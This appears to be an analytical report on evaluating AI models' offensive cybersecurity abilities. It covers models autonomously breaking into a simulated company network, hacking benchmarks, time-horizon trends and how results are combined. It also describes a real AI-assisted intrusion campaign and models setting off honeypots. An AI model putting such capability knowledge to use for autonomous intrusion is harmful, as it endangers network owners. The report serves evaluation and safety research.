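| Condition | Likely effect on the models' success |
|---|---|
| Cyber safeguards off | Higher than for the public versions |
| Automatic protection software, but no person or AI responding to alerts | Higher |
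| A misconfigured router let the models reach internal systems from the start, though without login credentials | Higher |
| Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored login details, switched off for technical reasons | Higher |
| Security updates only from before September 2026 | Higher, if later updates fix flaws that the models used |
| One narrow goal | Higher than for an attack that must also steal data or stay hidden |
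| A small network on the company's own premises, with no cloud services, real users or neglected old systems | Unclear: less to search, but also fewer careless mistakes to exploit |
| No internet access | Probably lower |
| No human guidance, and a scaffold and budget that could be better | Lower |

The lack of responders probably matters a lot, because the attacks were slow. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted more than 15 hours, long enough for an alert security team to notice and intervene. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the results were not evidence that a model could evade a capable team, or that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he thought it was possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

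The router fault changed what the test measured. AISI had meant the models to start outside the protected systems, but they started "from a position of assumed compromise" (AISI, quoted by Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). A real intruder might reach a similar position through an infected office computer, so the result is still useful, but it doesn't show that the models could have reached that position by themselves. AISI plans to test the next version from two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside.

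AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling". This is reasonable as a claim about effort, because a better scaffold, a larger budget or human guidance could make the models more effective. It does not extend to other starting positions or better-protected networks. The models solved 12 of 12 runs, but they might have solved fewer if the router had worked as intended. AISI also did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, only what they could do alone.

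### The failed forecast

AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. Both Astra models, released that year, solved it the first time AISI used it. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, told The Guardian. According to the Romanian news report *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* (cursdeguvernare.ro), AISI had raised its forecasts throughout the year, but progress still exceeded them.

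The failed forecast is evidence of fast progress, since the forecasters should have known how hard their own range was. However, their forecast was presumably about the range as designed, and the router fault made the version the models faced easier. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures show that even this version was not trivial. It is unknown whether the Astra models would also have solved the intended version before the end of the year.

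### AgentCyberRange

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai have built an alternative that other teams can download and inspect. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) divides an attack into two parts and tests them separately. The first is getting in through a web application, tested with 110 vulnerabilities in 15 real applications. Of the vulnerabilities, 18 were zero-days when the researchers collected them, 56 were public, and the researchers added 36 themselves. The second is spreading through the internal network, tested on eight ranges with 156 machines in total. Only 43 of the machines are part of an intended attack route and the rest are decoys, so the model also has to choose which machines to pursue.

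Liu and colleagues tested six systems, each a model running in a coding tool, and ran every task three times. GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex did best. Without hints it exploited 16.1% of the web vulnerabilities in an average run, and its success rate on the internal networks was 31.7%. Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code came second on both, with 14.5% on the web tasks and 15.0% on the networks, not counting 12 attempts in which it refused to continue. The weakest system, which used Kimi 2.6, scored 3.0% and 5.7%.

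These percentages are not comparable with AISI's completion rates. On the internal networks, Liu and colleagues give credit for each machine the model takes over, so a score of 31.7% does not mean that GPT-5.5 completed about a third of the attacks. In one range, it took over several machines but did not reach the end of the route.

The time limits also differ greatly. Liu and colleagues stopped each attempt after two hours, or earlier if it reached a fixed number of actions. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest solution of Zero Energy took more than five hours, so a two-hour limit would have reduced its score from 12 of 12 to 0 of 12.

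When the researchers told GPT-5.5 which web pages were vulnerable and what kind of flaw each had, its score rose from 16.1% to 33.0%. Without hints, most of its failures came from not finding the vulnerable page. It found 35% of the flaws two interactions away from the starting page, but only 11% of those six away. On the internal networks, the systems wasted effort on machines with no weakness and often failed to search a captured machine for information that would have led them further.

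Some ranges have defences that react. In a few, an AI agent plays the defender and responds to suspicious activity. Others contain honeypots, which are decoy services that raise an alarm when an intruder touches them. The attacking models adapted when protective software removed their files, but they repeatedly set off honeypots and left warnings in the logs. This supports Haigh's caution about capable security teams, though these models are older than the Astra ones.

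AgentCyberRange and Zero Energy complement each other. AgentCyberRange tests entry from the outside but omits attacks on Windows account systems, which are central to Zero Energy. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their automatic checks may miss valid routes they did not foresee. In the web tests, for example, GPT-5.5 found a zero-day in ComfyUI, a popular program for generating images and other media. The zero-day was outside the test set, so it earned no credit in the main score.

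### Twelve runs on one network

GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs are strong evidence that it can solve Zero Energy reliably. If its true success rate on that network is $p$, and the runs are independent, the probability of 12 successes is $p^{12}$. The lower end of a 95% interval is the rate at which such a perfect record would have a probability of only 2.5%:

$$p^{12} = 0.025 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 0.025^{1/12} \approx 0.74$$

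So the data fit any success rate from about 74% to 100%. For GPT-6 Astra's 11 of 11, the lower end is about 72%.

These figures apply only to Zero Energy as AISI tested it. Repeated runs on the same network keep the same machines, settings and mistakes. AISI's review missed the router fault, and the network had it during all 23 successful runs. A thousand more runs would have given a more precise success rate for the faulty network but no information about the rate without the fault.

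All 12 successes were on one network, so they amount to a sample of one for a claim about company networks in general. Suppose that a model could solve half of all networks every time and the other half never. Its first success would show that this network was in the solvable half, and the next 11 would add no information. If each network is either always or never solvable, the same formula with one success instead of 12 gives a lower bound of 2.5% for the share of solvable networks. Twelve successes on 12 randomly chosen networks would have given a lower bound of 74%.

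Most real cases lie in between, with a success rate that varies from network to network. Suppose an evaluator picks $m$ networks at random, runs the model $r$ times on each, and takes the average as an estimate $\hat\mu$ of the success rate across all networks. The variance of the estimate is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\tau^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma^2}{mr}$$

where $\tau^2$ is the variance of the success rate between networks and $\sigma^2$ is the average variance of a single run's result within a network. More runs reduce only the second term, while more networks reduce both.

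If the average success rate is 50% and $\tau$ is 0.3, networks typically differ from the average by about 30 percentage points, and $\sigma^2 = 0.5 \times 0.5 - 0.3^2 = 0.16$.

| Design | Total runs | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 network, 12 runs | 12 | 32 |
| 1 network, 1,000 runs | 1,000 | 30 |
| 12 networks, 1 run each | 12 | 14 |
| 8 networks, 3 runs each | 24 | 13 |

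The last row has the same layout as AgentCyberRange's network tests, whose results suggest that networks differ greatly. The best systems took over nearly everything on some of the eight ranges but never got past the entry point on others. Repeated runs are still useful because results also varied on the same target. GPT-5.5 found 31 web vulnerabilities across three runs, but 14 of those appeared in only one run. The eight ranges are not a random sample of company networks, so the true uncertainty is larger than the formula implies.

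New networks are also less informative if the same people designed the earlier ones. The security company SpecterOps helped build Zero Energy, and its *Cyber Ranges for AI* quotes AISI crediting the company with designing and building earlier ranges. If SpecterOps' designers tend to overlook the same kind of weakness each time, a model that is good at finding that weakness could do well on all of these ranges.

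Irregular's tests give some idea of how much using a varied set of scenarios can change the results. Its CyScenarioBench suite of longer attack scenarios tests planning and recovery from failure, as a range does. Irregular reports average success rates on the suite of 59% for GPT-6 Astra and 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On Zero Energy, Astra scored 100% and Sol scored 0%.

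## How test results become a time horizon

Success rates on CyScenarioBench and Zero Energy cannot be compared directly because the tasks differ in difficulty. Any test's success rate also stops tracking progress once models complete nearly all of its tasks. METR's method tries to avoid both problems by measuring a task's difficulty as the time a skilled person needs to complete it. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured this way, that it completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. The *doubling time* is how long it takes for the time horizon of the best models to double.

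### From human times to a curve

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) developed the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, using about 170 tasks. The shortest take a professional about a second and the longest 30 hours. Most of the people who attempted them were software engineers or specialists in machine learning or security, with about five years' experience on average. The researchers collected more than 800 human attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. They had no human times for 21 tasks and used their own estimates instead.

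A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. A single slow person affects this less than the ordinary average. For example, if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half. Leaving out failed attempts probably matters more than the choice of average. Only 286 of 558 attempts on the longer tasks succeeded. The people who failed would likely have needed more time than those who succeeded, and if so, the recorded times are too short for a typical professional.

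AI agents then attempt the same tasks, about eight times each in the original study. Where a task has a graded score, the researchers set a pass mark at roughly human performance, so that every attempt counts as a success or a failure. For each model they fit a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and always stays between 0 and 1:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-b(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

Here $t$ is the task's human time, $h$ is the model's 50% horizon, and $b$ is the slope, which determines how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the exponent is zero, so the probability is 50%. Fitting finds the values of $h$ and $b$ that make the observed successes and failures most probable.

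Suppose a model has $h = 180$ minutes and $b = 0.7$. Each doubling of task length then multiplies the odds of success by $e^{-0.7}$, which is almost exactly one half. The odds are even at three hours, two to one at 90 minutes, and four to one, or 80%, at about 45 minutes. For the precise 80% horizon, set $P = 0.8$:

$$\log_2 h - \log_2 t = \frac{\ln 4}{0.7} \approx 1.98 \quad\Rightarrow\quad t \approx \frac{180}{2^{1.98}} \approx 46 \text{ minutes}$$

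The same curve gives the model a 33% chance on a six-hour task and 20% on a twelve-hour one.

The 80% horizon depends heavily on the slope. If the 50% horizon stays at three hours, the 80% horizon is 26 minutes with a slope of 0.5 and 69 minutes with a slope of 1. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes between about 0.54 and 0.69. Horizons at higher reliability levels are harder to measure. In the worked example, the 99% horizon is just under two minutes, so measuring it would require many very short tasks, and a few broken ones could ruin the estimate. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's page of current results, gives similar reasons for not reporting a 99% horizon.

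Kwa and colleagues also adjust the fit for similar tasks. They group these into families and weight each task by one over the square root of its family's size, because a model that can do one task in a family can probably do many of the others. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

### What a horizon does and doesn't mean

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works on them. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length, because human time is only a rough guide to how difficult a task is for a model. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had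 mixed results on the rest.

The people METR times are also new to the task. When Kwa and colleagues tested repairs to METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. A model with a two-hour horizon may therefore be able to do only what an experienced insider does in a few minutes. This matters less for hacking than for ordinary office work, since an outside attacker usually starts without inside knowledge too.

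### From horizons to a doubling time

To measure progress, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against the model's release date and fits a straight line. Exponential growth appears as a straight line on this plot, and the slope gives the doubling time. If the best horizon rises from 30 minutes to four hours over 15 months, it has doubled three times, once every five months.

Kwa and colleagues found that time horizons rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025, with a fitted doubling time of 207 days. They resampled the task families, tasks and runs at random 10,000 times and recalculated the doubling time for each sample, which gave a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days.

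Kwa and colleagues trust this trend more than any single model's horizon because the errors in the horizons are strongly correlated. If the chosen tasks happen to be easy for AI, every model's horizon comes out too long. If they are all too long by the same factor, the trend line moves up but keeps its slope. The choice between the 50% and 80% horizons also makes little difference to the trend. If the logistic slope $b$ is the same for every model, the 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon, so both double at the same rate. Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 204 days for the 80% horizon.

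Errors in fitting the curve can change the results. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake that had affected its published measurements. The mistake was in its regularisation, a penalty that discourages extreme values when the curve is fitted.

### Three estimates for hacking

Sean Peters, a software engineer who later founded Lyptus Research, applied the method to hacking in July 2025. His *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* covers five benchmarks, with tasks ranging from half-second terminal commands to CTF puzzles with human times of up to 25 hours. He found that the time horizon doubled about every five months. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, had a 50% horizon of six minutes.

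Peters called the study a rough research note, and its design was limited. Each model tried each task once and could use its tools at most 15 or 25 times on a CTF puzzle. The oldest models could not operate as agents, so he gave them zero on all the CTF tasks without running them. He thought it nearly certain that many of the tasks were in the models' training data. The small o4-mini outperformed larger models such as o3, which he attributed to statistical noise.

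Lyptus Research repeated the study with more resources. Clark (2026), an Anthropic co-founder, quotes the main results in his newsletter, *Import AI 452*. Lyptus added CVE-Bench and CyberGym to Peters's five benchmarks so that the longer tasks included flaws in real software as well as puzzles. Its data cover 291 tasks, and its ten professionals helped calibrate the human times. The horizon doubled every 9.8 months for models since 2019 and every 5.7 months for models since 2024. GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 had 50% horizons of 3.1 and 3.2 hours, above both trend lines. GLM-5, the newest downloadable model in the study, was 5.7 months behind the leading closed models, so its horizon was about half of theirs at the 5.7-month doubling time.

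The longer trend depends heavily on a few old models. By Clark's list, the only models from before 2024 that Lyptus tested were GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* puts GPT-2's horizon in the study at 30 seconds. Growth from 30 seconds to 3.2 hours in seven years is 8.6 doublings, or one every 9.8 months. If GPT-2's horizon had been two seconds, as it was on METR's software tasks, the doubling time would be 6.7 months. The 5.7-month figure does not depend on these models, although it covers a shorter period.

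Lyptus's horizons also cannot simply be plotted as later points on Peters's trend line. At Peters's doubling time, a six-minute horizon in April 2025, when o4-mini came out, would have grown to about 24 minutes by February 2026. Lyptus's best horizon was eight times that. If both measurements were on the same scale, horizons would have doubled every two months, much faster than either study found. Most of the gap probably comes from differences between the studies in the tasks, the human times and the limits on the agents.

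AISI reports 80% horizons for its self-contained hacking tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. With a slope of 0.7, this would correspond to a 50% horizon of about an hour, so the 16-minute figure is not directly comparable with Lyptus's three hours. In February 2026, AISI revised its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, from eight months in November 2025.

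| Estimate | Success level | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, software tasks, 2019–2025 | 50% | 6.8 months | 3.4 times |
| Peters, 2019–2025 | 50% | about 5 months | 5.3 times |
| Lyptus Research, since 2019 | 50% | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| Lyptus Research, since 2024 | 50% | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| AISI, estimate of November 2025 | 80% | 8 months | 2.8 times |
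| AISI, estimate of February 2026, since late 2024 | 80% | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |

As the last column shows, a one-hour horizon grows to nearly six hours within a year if it doubles every 4.7 months, but to less than three hours if it doubles every eight months.

To check whether its February estimate depended on any one model, AISI left out each model in turn and got doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This range suggests that no single model drove the estimate, but it doesn't show how far new data could move the estimate, which had nearly halved in three months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than even the faster trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether their results were an isolated jump or the start of a new trend.

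Epoch AI found a similar jump without using human completion times. It combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, mostly on building exploits, into a single index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the index's trend since early 2025, and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. So the jump is unlikely to come only from AISI's time estimates.

### Whose time counts as human time?

Measuring human times is expensive, and for hacking tasks most of the projects have relied partly on estimates. Peters, who is not a security professional, estimated most of his times with help from an AI model, and found he relied on it more as the tasks grew longer and more complex. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and asked experts to estimate the rest. Lyptus's study spent about $10,000 on experts, according to *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering*,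 the Manifund funding page for Peters's move into research. At $100 an hour, for example, that would pay for 100 hours of work, compared with METR's 2,529 hours.

Peters anchored his estimates for CTF puzzles to Cybench's first solve times, which are the times the first team took to solve each puzzle in the original competition. The fastest team in a large competition can be much faster than a typical expert. Suppose 100 teams solve a puzzle with a median time of four hours, and the logarithms of their times follow a bell curve, with about two thirds of the teams within a factor of two of the median. The fastest team would be expected to finish in about 42 minutes. If 1,000 teams solved the same puzzle, the expected fastest time would be about 25 minutes.

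Using first solve times would therefore make the models' horizons too short. There can also be errors in the other direction, because a team may work on other puzzles first. Peters's six-minute horizon was about a tenth of the one METR had found for software. When a reader of his post raised the problem with first solve times, Peters agreed that it could explain a significant part of the gap.

A competition in March 2025 supports this explanation. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) reports on an AI track at Cyber Apocalypse, an annual contest that attracted 8,129 human teams that year. Two AI teams entered four agents, and the best finished in the top 10%. The study put the 50% horizon at about an hour of a median participant's effort, ten times Peters's figure from a few months later. However, it describes the comparison group inconsistently, since the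 caption of the relevant chart refers to the top 1% of human teams. Those groups could easily differ a lot.

If every human time is wrong by the same factor, the doubling time is still correct, so Peters's estimate of about five months could be roughly right even if his six minutes was far too low. But the factor may differ between tasks. Suppose the best models progress from 30-minute tasks to eight-hour tasks in 20 months. That is four doublings, one every five months. If the evaluators give the 30-minute tasks a human time of 15 minutes but get the eight-hour tasks right, they will count five doublings and report a doubling time of four months.

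Errors in estimated human times may have shortened the doubling time when Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. For recent models, the doubling time was around 70 days, compared with 143 days on their own tasks. They suspect that the time estimates for the easier problems were too low for people who did not know the code. If so, such errors can halve a doubling time, which is more than the difference between most of the estimates for hacking.

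### Running out of long tasks

When a model solves every task, the formula can give only a lower limit for the horizon, because every increase in $h$ makes the perfect record slightly more probable. Well before that point, small differences in success rate produce large differences in the horizon. With a slope of 0.7, a model that solves 90% of eight-hour tasks has an 80% horizon of about 18 hours, and one that solves 95% has a horizon of about 37 hours. Telling these two models apart would require many long tasks.

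AISI had six tasks of eight hours or more, the longest 12 hours, and only a few human timings for them. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt. If we treat the six as a random sample of long tasks, a perfect record is compatible with a true success rate as low as 54%, by the same calculation as for the 12 runs on Zero Energy. The shorter tasks add some information to the fit, but they can't show at what task length a model's reliability begins to drop if it hasn't dropped yet. AISI's error bars for the two models therefore extend very far upwards.

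METR has the same difficulty with its software tasks. When it added an early version of Mythos Preview in May 2026, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. An evaluator can be confident that such a model is better than its predecessors without knowing whether its horizon is 20 hours or 100. This also makes the doubling time uncertain, because the newest model is at the end of the trend line and strongly affects its slope.

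Longer tasks would solve this, but timing five experts on a 40-hour task takes 200 hours of skilled work, and some of the experts will fail. Estimating how long experts would need takes less work, but then the newest and most important part of the trend depends on the least reliable human times.

### How the token budget changes the horizon

Besides delaying saturation, AISI's cap of 2.5 million tokens per task keeps results comparable over time, since every model gets the same budget. But the cap also causes some failures that don't reflect a lack of skill. For example, GPT-5.5 was inconsistent on only one long task under the cap, and it solved that task on every attempt when AISI removed the cap.

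Lyptus gave models two million tokens per task in its main experiment. The Decoder reports that raising the budget to ten million increased GPT-5.3 Codex's 50% horizon from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. That is about 1.8 doublings, which would take ten months on Lyptus's recent trend. Two projects with different token budgets could therefore report very different horizons for the same model, so a horizon is hard to interpret without its budget.

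The increase may overstate the effect of the larger token budget. According to an unsigned summary of the study, *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, Lyptus repeated only the failed runs at the larger budget. If that is correct, the model got a second chance as well as more tokens. With a slope of 0.7 and independent attempts, retrying failures at the old budget would have raised the horizon from 3.1 to about 7.4 hours. The real effect would be smaller, because models fail some tasks every time. If GPT-5.3 Codex followed GPT-5's pattern of thirds, and its success rate on the mixed third was about 50%, retries alone would have raised the horizon to roughly 4.3 hours. In that case, most of the increase came from the extra tokens.

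The same summary gives 6.8 hours as the longest human time in the study. A horizon of 10.5 hours would then be longer than any task Lyptus used, so it would depend on the curve keeping its shape where there are no data.

A larger token budget changes the doubling time only if some models gain more from it than others. If every model's horizon were 3.4 times as long with ten million tokens, the trend line would move up without getting steeper. Suppose instead that the newest model gains that much and a model from two years earlier gains nothing. At 5.7 months per doubling, there are 4.2 doublings in two years. The larger budget adds another 1.8, for a total of 6.0, or one doubling every four months.

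The Lyptus researchers think their trend understates the rate of progress, but the increase they reported is for a single model, so it cannot show by itself that older models gain less. AISI found on its cyber ranges that recent models benefit most from more tokens, which makes the researchers' view more plausible if the same is true of shorter hacking tasks.

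## How results from separate projects are combined

A time horizon condenses hundreds of attempts from a single project into one number. Methods for combining results across projects range from listing findings in an article to fitting one statistical model to thousands of scores. The formal methods give more precise answers, but that precision depends on assumptions about independence that an informal list can leave unstated.

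### Listing results that agree

In late 2025, Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* pointed to "multiple independent signals" of a significant rise in what models can do. There were four main ones:

- The best score on Cybench rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025.
- XBOW, a company developing an AI system that tests defences by trying to break in, reported that its agent had reached first place on the leaderboard of HackerOne, where human experts had usually led.
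- A skilled team of intruders used an AI model in a real campaign, known as GTG-1002, though people still chose the targets and checked the output. Peters cites Anthropic's estimate that its model did 80–90% of the tactical work, against roughly 30 targets.
- On the hardest of Irregular's private single-skill tasks, success rates rose from near zero in mid-2025 to about 60% by late autumn.

A list can include any kind of evidence, which is useful because a benchmark score and a real intrusion have no common unit. However, it can show only the direction of change. The four signals suggest that capability increased, but they can't be added together to estimate by how much.

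Irregular has good grounds for calling the signals independent with respect to contamination. Contamination could have inflated the Cybench scores, but it is a much less likely explanation for progress on private tasks, and it hardly explains a real intrusion. But XBOW and the GTG-1002 intruders each built a special system, or scaffold, around their model, and Irregular thinks better scaffolds explain part of the rise on its own tasks. Improved scaffolds could therefore have strengthened at least three of the four signals, even if the models themselves had improved less. This matters a lot for estimating how fast the models are improving, but little for assessing the threat from attackers, who can build scaffolds too.

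A list also has no rule for which results to include. An author looking for agreement can omit contrary results, and readers cannot tell how many were left out.

Developers use a similar method to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold in their safety policies. The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 report lists five abilities that may strongly indicate a model has crossed one: planning attacks, finding new zero-day exploits, developing complex malware, gaining more privileges in a system, and attacking a well-defended target without human help. Developers are supposed to consider the five together and ask whether the model does significantly better than other available resources. The outcome is a yes-or-no decision, but the Forum offers no rule for discounting overlapping evidence.

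The wording of a threshold can partly determine how to combine evidence. OpenAI's "High" threshold, as the Forum reproduces it, covers a model that automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets *or* automates the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. One convincing result of either kind is enough to meet the threshold, so averaging it with a weak result of the other kind would be a mistake.

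A developer needs to know how much its tests depend on each other. Suppose each of five tests has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous capability. If the misses are independent, the chance that all five miss it is $0.2^5$, or about 1 in 3,000. If one shared fault, such as too small a token budget, causes all the misses, the chance is 1 in 5.

### Joint testing

Two projects can also plan their work together. In December 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, which has since become CAISI, and the UK's AISI tested OpenAI's o1 before its release. They report running separate tests but working together on methods and interpretation (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). The table gives their hacking results, where a model got credit for a task if any of ten attempts succeeded.

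| Institute and tasks | o1 | Best of the comparison models |
|---|---|---|
| US: 40 Cybench tasks | 45% | 35% |
| UK: tasks for technical people without security expertise | 79% | 90% |
| UK: tasks for apprentices in security | 46% | 46% |

The institutes published these results side by side without merging them. o1 scored higher than the comparison models on the US tasks, but level with or below them on the British tasks. A single average would have hidden this disagreement. o1's lead on the US tasks was four tasks out of 40, and each of the two US scores has a standard error of about eight percentage points, so o1 may not have been better at all.

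The British set had 47 tasks, 32 of them private, so contamination of Cybench would not have affected most of it. But both institutes tested the same early version of o1, which had trouble using tools and formatting its output. Both changed their agents to work around this, and if the changes were not enough, both underestimated o1. Discussing methods and interpretation helps each institute catch the other's mistakes, but it also makes them more likely to settle doubtful points in the same way.

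The joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July 2026 was more closely integrated. CAISI and AISI attributed every test to both institutes and did not disclose which institute ran which test. The Last Ones is AISI's cyber range, and CAISI had already built its own version of ExploitBench, so each may have contributed the test it knew best. Kimi K3's unusual hosting arrangements limited the institutes to a selection of tests.

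Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. On The Last Ones, which has 32 steps, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the most capable American models reached step 28.5. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 was better than GLM-5.2 but well below the leading models. The two tests use very different tasks, so their agreement supports the ranking.

Even the same benchmark can give different scores for the same model. In its own assessment of GLM-5.2 that month, CAISI reported 21.4% on ExploitBench, with a standard error of 0.9 points, compared with 24% in the joint assessment. If the joint score is about as precise, chance alone would produce a gap this large only about one time in 20, so the set-ups may have differed, which the standard error does not account for.

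Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* provides a separate check with three other sets of tasks. Kimi K3 was the first downloadable model Irregular had tested to solve any challenge in CyScenarioBench, where GLM-5.2 had solved none. But Kimi K3 solved nothing in FrontierCyber, and the strongest closed models kept a clear lead. This ranking matches the joint assessment's, and a flaw in ExploitBench or The Last Ones could not have caused it. However, Heldt and colleagues got a contrary result in a test on five programs, which put Kimi K3 far above GPT-5.6 Sol.

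### Two measures within one project

A project can also compare two of its own measures. In July 2026, AISI estimated how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, lag behind the best closed ones. It matched an open-weight model with a closed model that had a similar score and counted the months between their release dates.

GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on 70 of AISI's self-contained hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, which were released four months earlier, in February. On the cyber range The Last Ones, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI reported a lag of four to seven months, down from the six to ten months it had measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It gave the seven-month figure less weight, as it did in its other comparisons on ranges.

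Reporting a range was better than averaging the two figures. A model could be four months behind in individual skills and seven months behind in sustaining a long attack, and an average of five and a half months would describe neither. The method is also coarse, because the difference between AISI's two figures is the time between the releases of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. A modest change in GLM-5.2's score could therefore move the estimate by about three months.

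The range of four to seven months also fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro, the other model AISI tested. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the self-contained tasks. It was more than seven months behind on The Last Ones, where it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model that was seven months older and not among the leading models for hacking even when it came out.

Both measures come from AISI, so a mistake in how it runs agents could affect both. AISI checked for one possible problem by raising the token budget on the self-contained tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million and using all 96 of them. The open-weight models still matched the same closed models.

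### Averaging four doubling times

When several projects estimate the same quantity, the obvious way to combine their estimates is to average them. The last section explained how AISI, Lyptus Research and Peters made their hacking estimates. AISI itself calculated METR's figure from METR's software results.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Success level | Period | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | 4.7 months | 80% | Since late 2024 | Hacking |
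| Lyptus Research | 5.7 months | 50% | Since 2024 | Hacking |
| Peters | about 5 months | 50% | 2019–2025 | Hacking |
| METR | 4.2 months | 80% | Since late 2024 | Software engineering |

The simple average is

$$\frac{4.7 + 5.7 + 5 + 4.2}{4} = 4.9 \text{ months}$$

Its standard error is about 0.3 months, calculated only from how much the four figures differ. That apparent precision depends on treating them as independent estimates of one quantity, but they don't measure the same thing.

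Mixing 50% and 80% horizons is probably the smallest problem. The choice of level made little difference to METR's original trend, and AISI's November 2025 estimate was eight months at both levels.

The periods covered matter more. Peters's figure goes back to 2019, while the other three start in 2024. Replacing Lyptus's 5.7 months with the 9.8 months that The Decoder reports for Lyptus's trend since 2019 raises the average from 4.9 to 5.9 months. Horizons would then become about four times as long in a year, rather than five and a half times. The arithmetic doesn't determine which Lyptus figure to use.

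METR's result comes from software tasks, so it is indirect evidence of progress in hacking. The average of the other three results is 5.1 months. The four studies are also an odd sample for estimating progress in autonomous computer work generally, because three of them measure hacking.

### Weighting the estimates

A simple average gives a rough estimate the same weight as a precise one. The *inverse-variance average* corrects this. If project $i$ reports an estimate $x_i$ with standard error $s_i$, the combined estimate and its standard error are

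$$\hat\mu = \frac{\sum_i x_i/s_i^2}{\sum_i 1/s_i^2}, \qquad \operatorname{SE}(\hat\mu) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_i 1/s_i^2}}$$

Suppose AISI's estimate of 4.7 months had a standard error of 0.3 and Lyptus's estimate of 5.7 months had a standard error of 0.9. AISI's estimate would get nine times the weight of Lyptus's. The combined estimate would be 4.8 months, with a standard error of 0.28, slightly smaller than AISI's.

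The formula assumes that both projects estimate the same true value and that their errors are independent. A *random-effects* average drops the first assumption. Each project may have its own true value, because its tasks and methods differ, and these values vary around a common mean with variance $\tau^2$. The weights become $1/(s_i^2 + \tau^2)$. This variance between projects is analogous to the variance between networks in the calculation for cyber ranges.

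If $\tau$ is 0.6 months in the example, AISI's figure gets only 2.6 times the weight of Lyptus's. The average moves to 5.0 months, and its standard error doubles to 0.57 months. A very precise measurement from one project no longer dominates the average, because it is only weak evidence of what a project with different tasks would find.

Analysts can apply related methods within a benchmark. NIST, the American standards institute that houses CAISI, published a 2026 report by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues on using mixed models for AI evaluations. These models estimate how much each source contributes to the variation in results and how difficult each item is.

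A random-effects average still assumes independent errors, which is a serious weakness when projects share methods. Analysts usually estimate $\tau$ from the disagreement between projects, so a fault that shifts every project's result by the same amount doesn't affect the estimate. Sharing methods can even make the average look more reliable, because it tends to reduce disagreement, which lowers the estimate of $\tau$ and with it the standard error. With only four projects, the estimate of $\tau$ would be very uncertain even if they shared no methods.

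### Putting models and tasks on one scale

Averages need estimates of the same quantity, but most projects report success rates on different tasks. *Item response theory* (IRT), which psychologists developed for exams, deals with this by estimating the difficulty of the tasks and the capability of the models at the same time. CAISI uses its simplest version. If model $i$ has capability $\theta_i$ and task $j$ has difficulty $\delta_j$, the probability of success is

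$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

This is the same S-shaped curve that METR uses for time horizons, but METR sets a task's difficulty beforehand from human working time, whereas IRT infers it from which models succeed. Errors in the human times therefore can't affect an IRT scale, but the scale also doesn't show how long a person would need.

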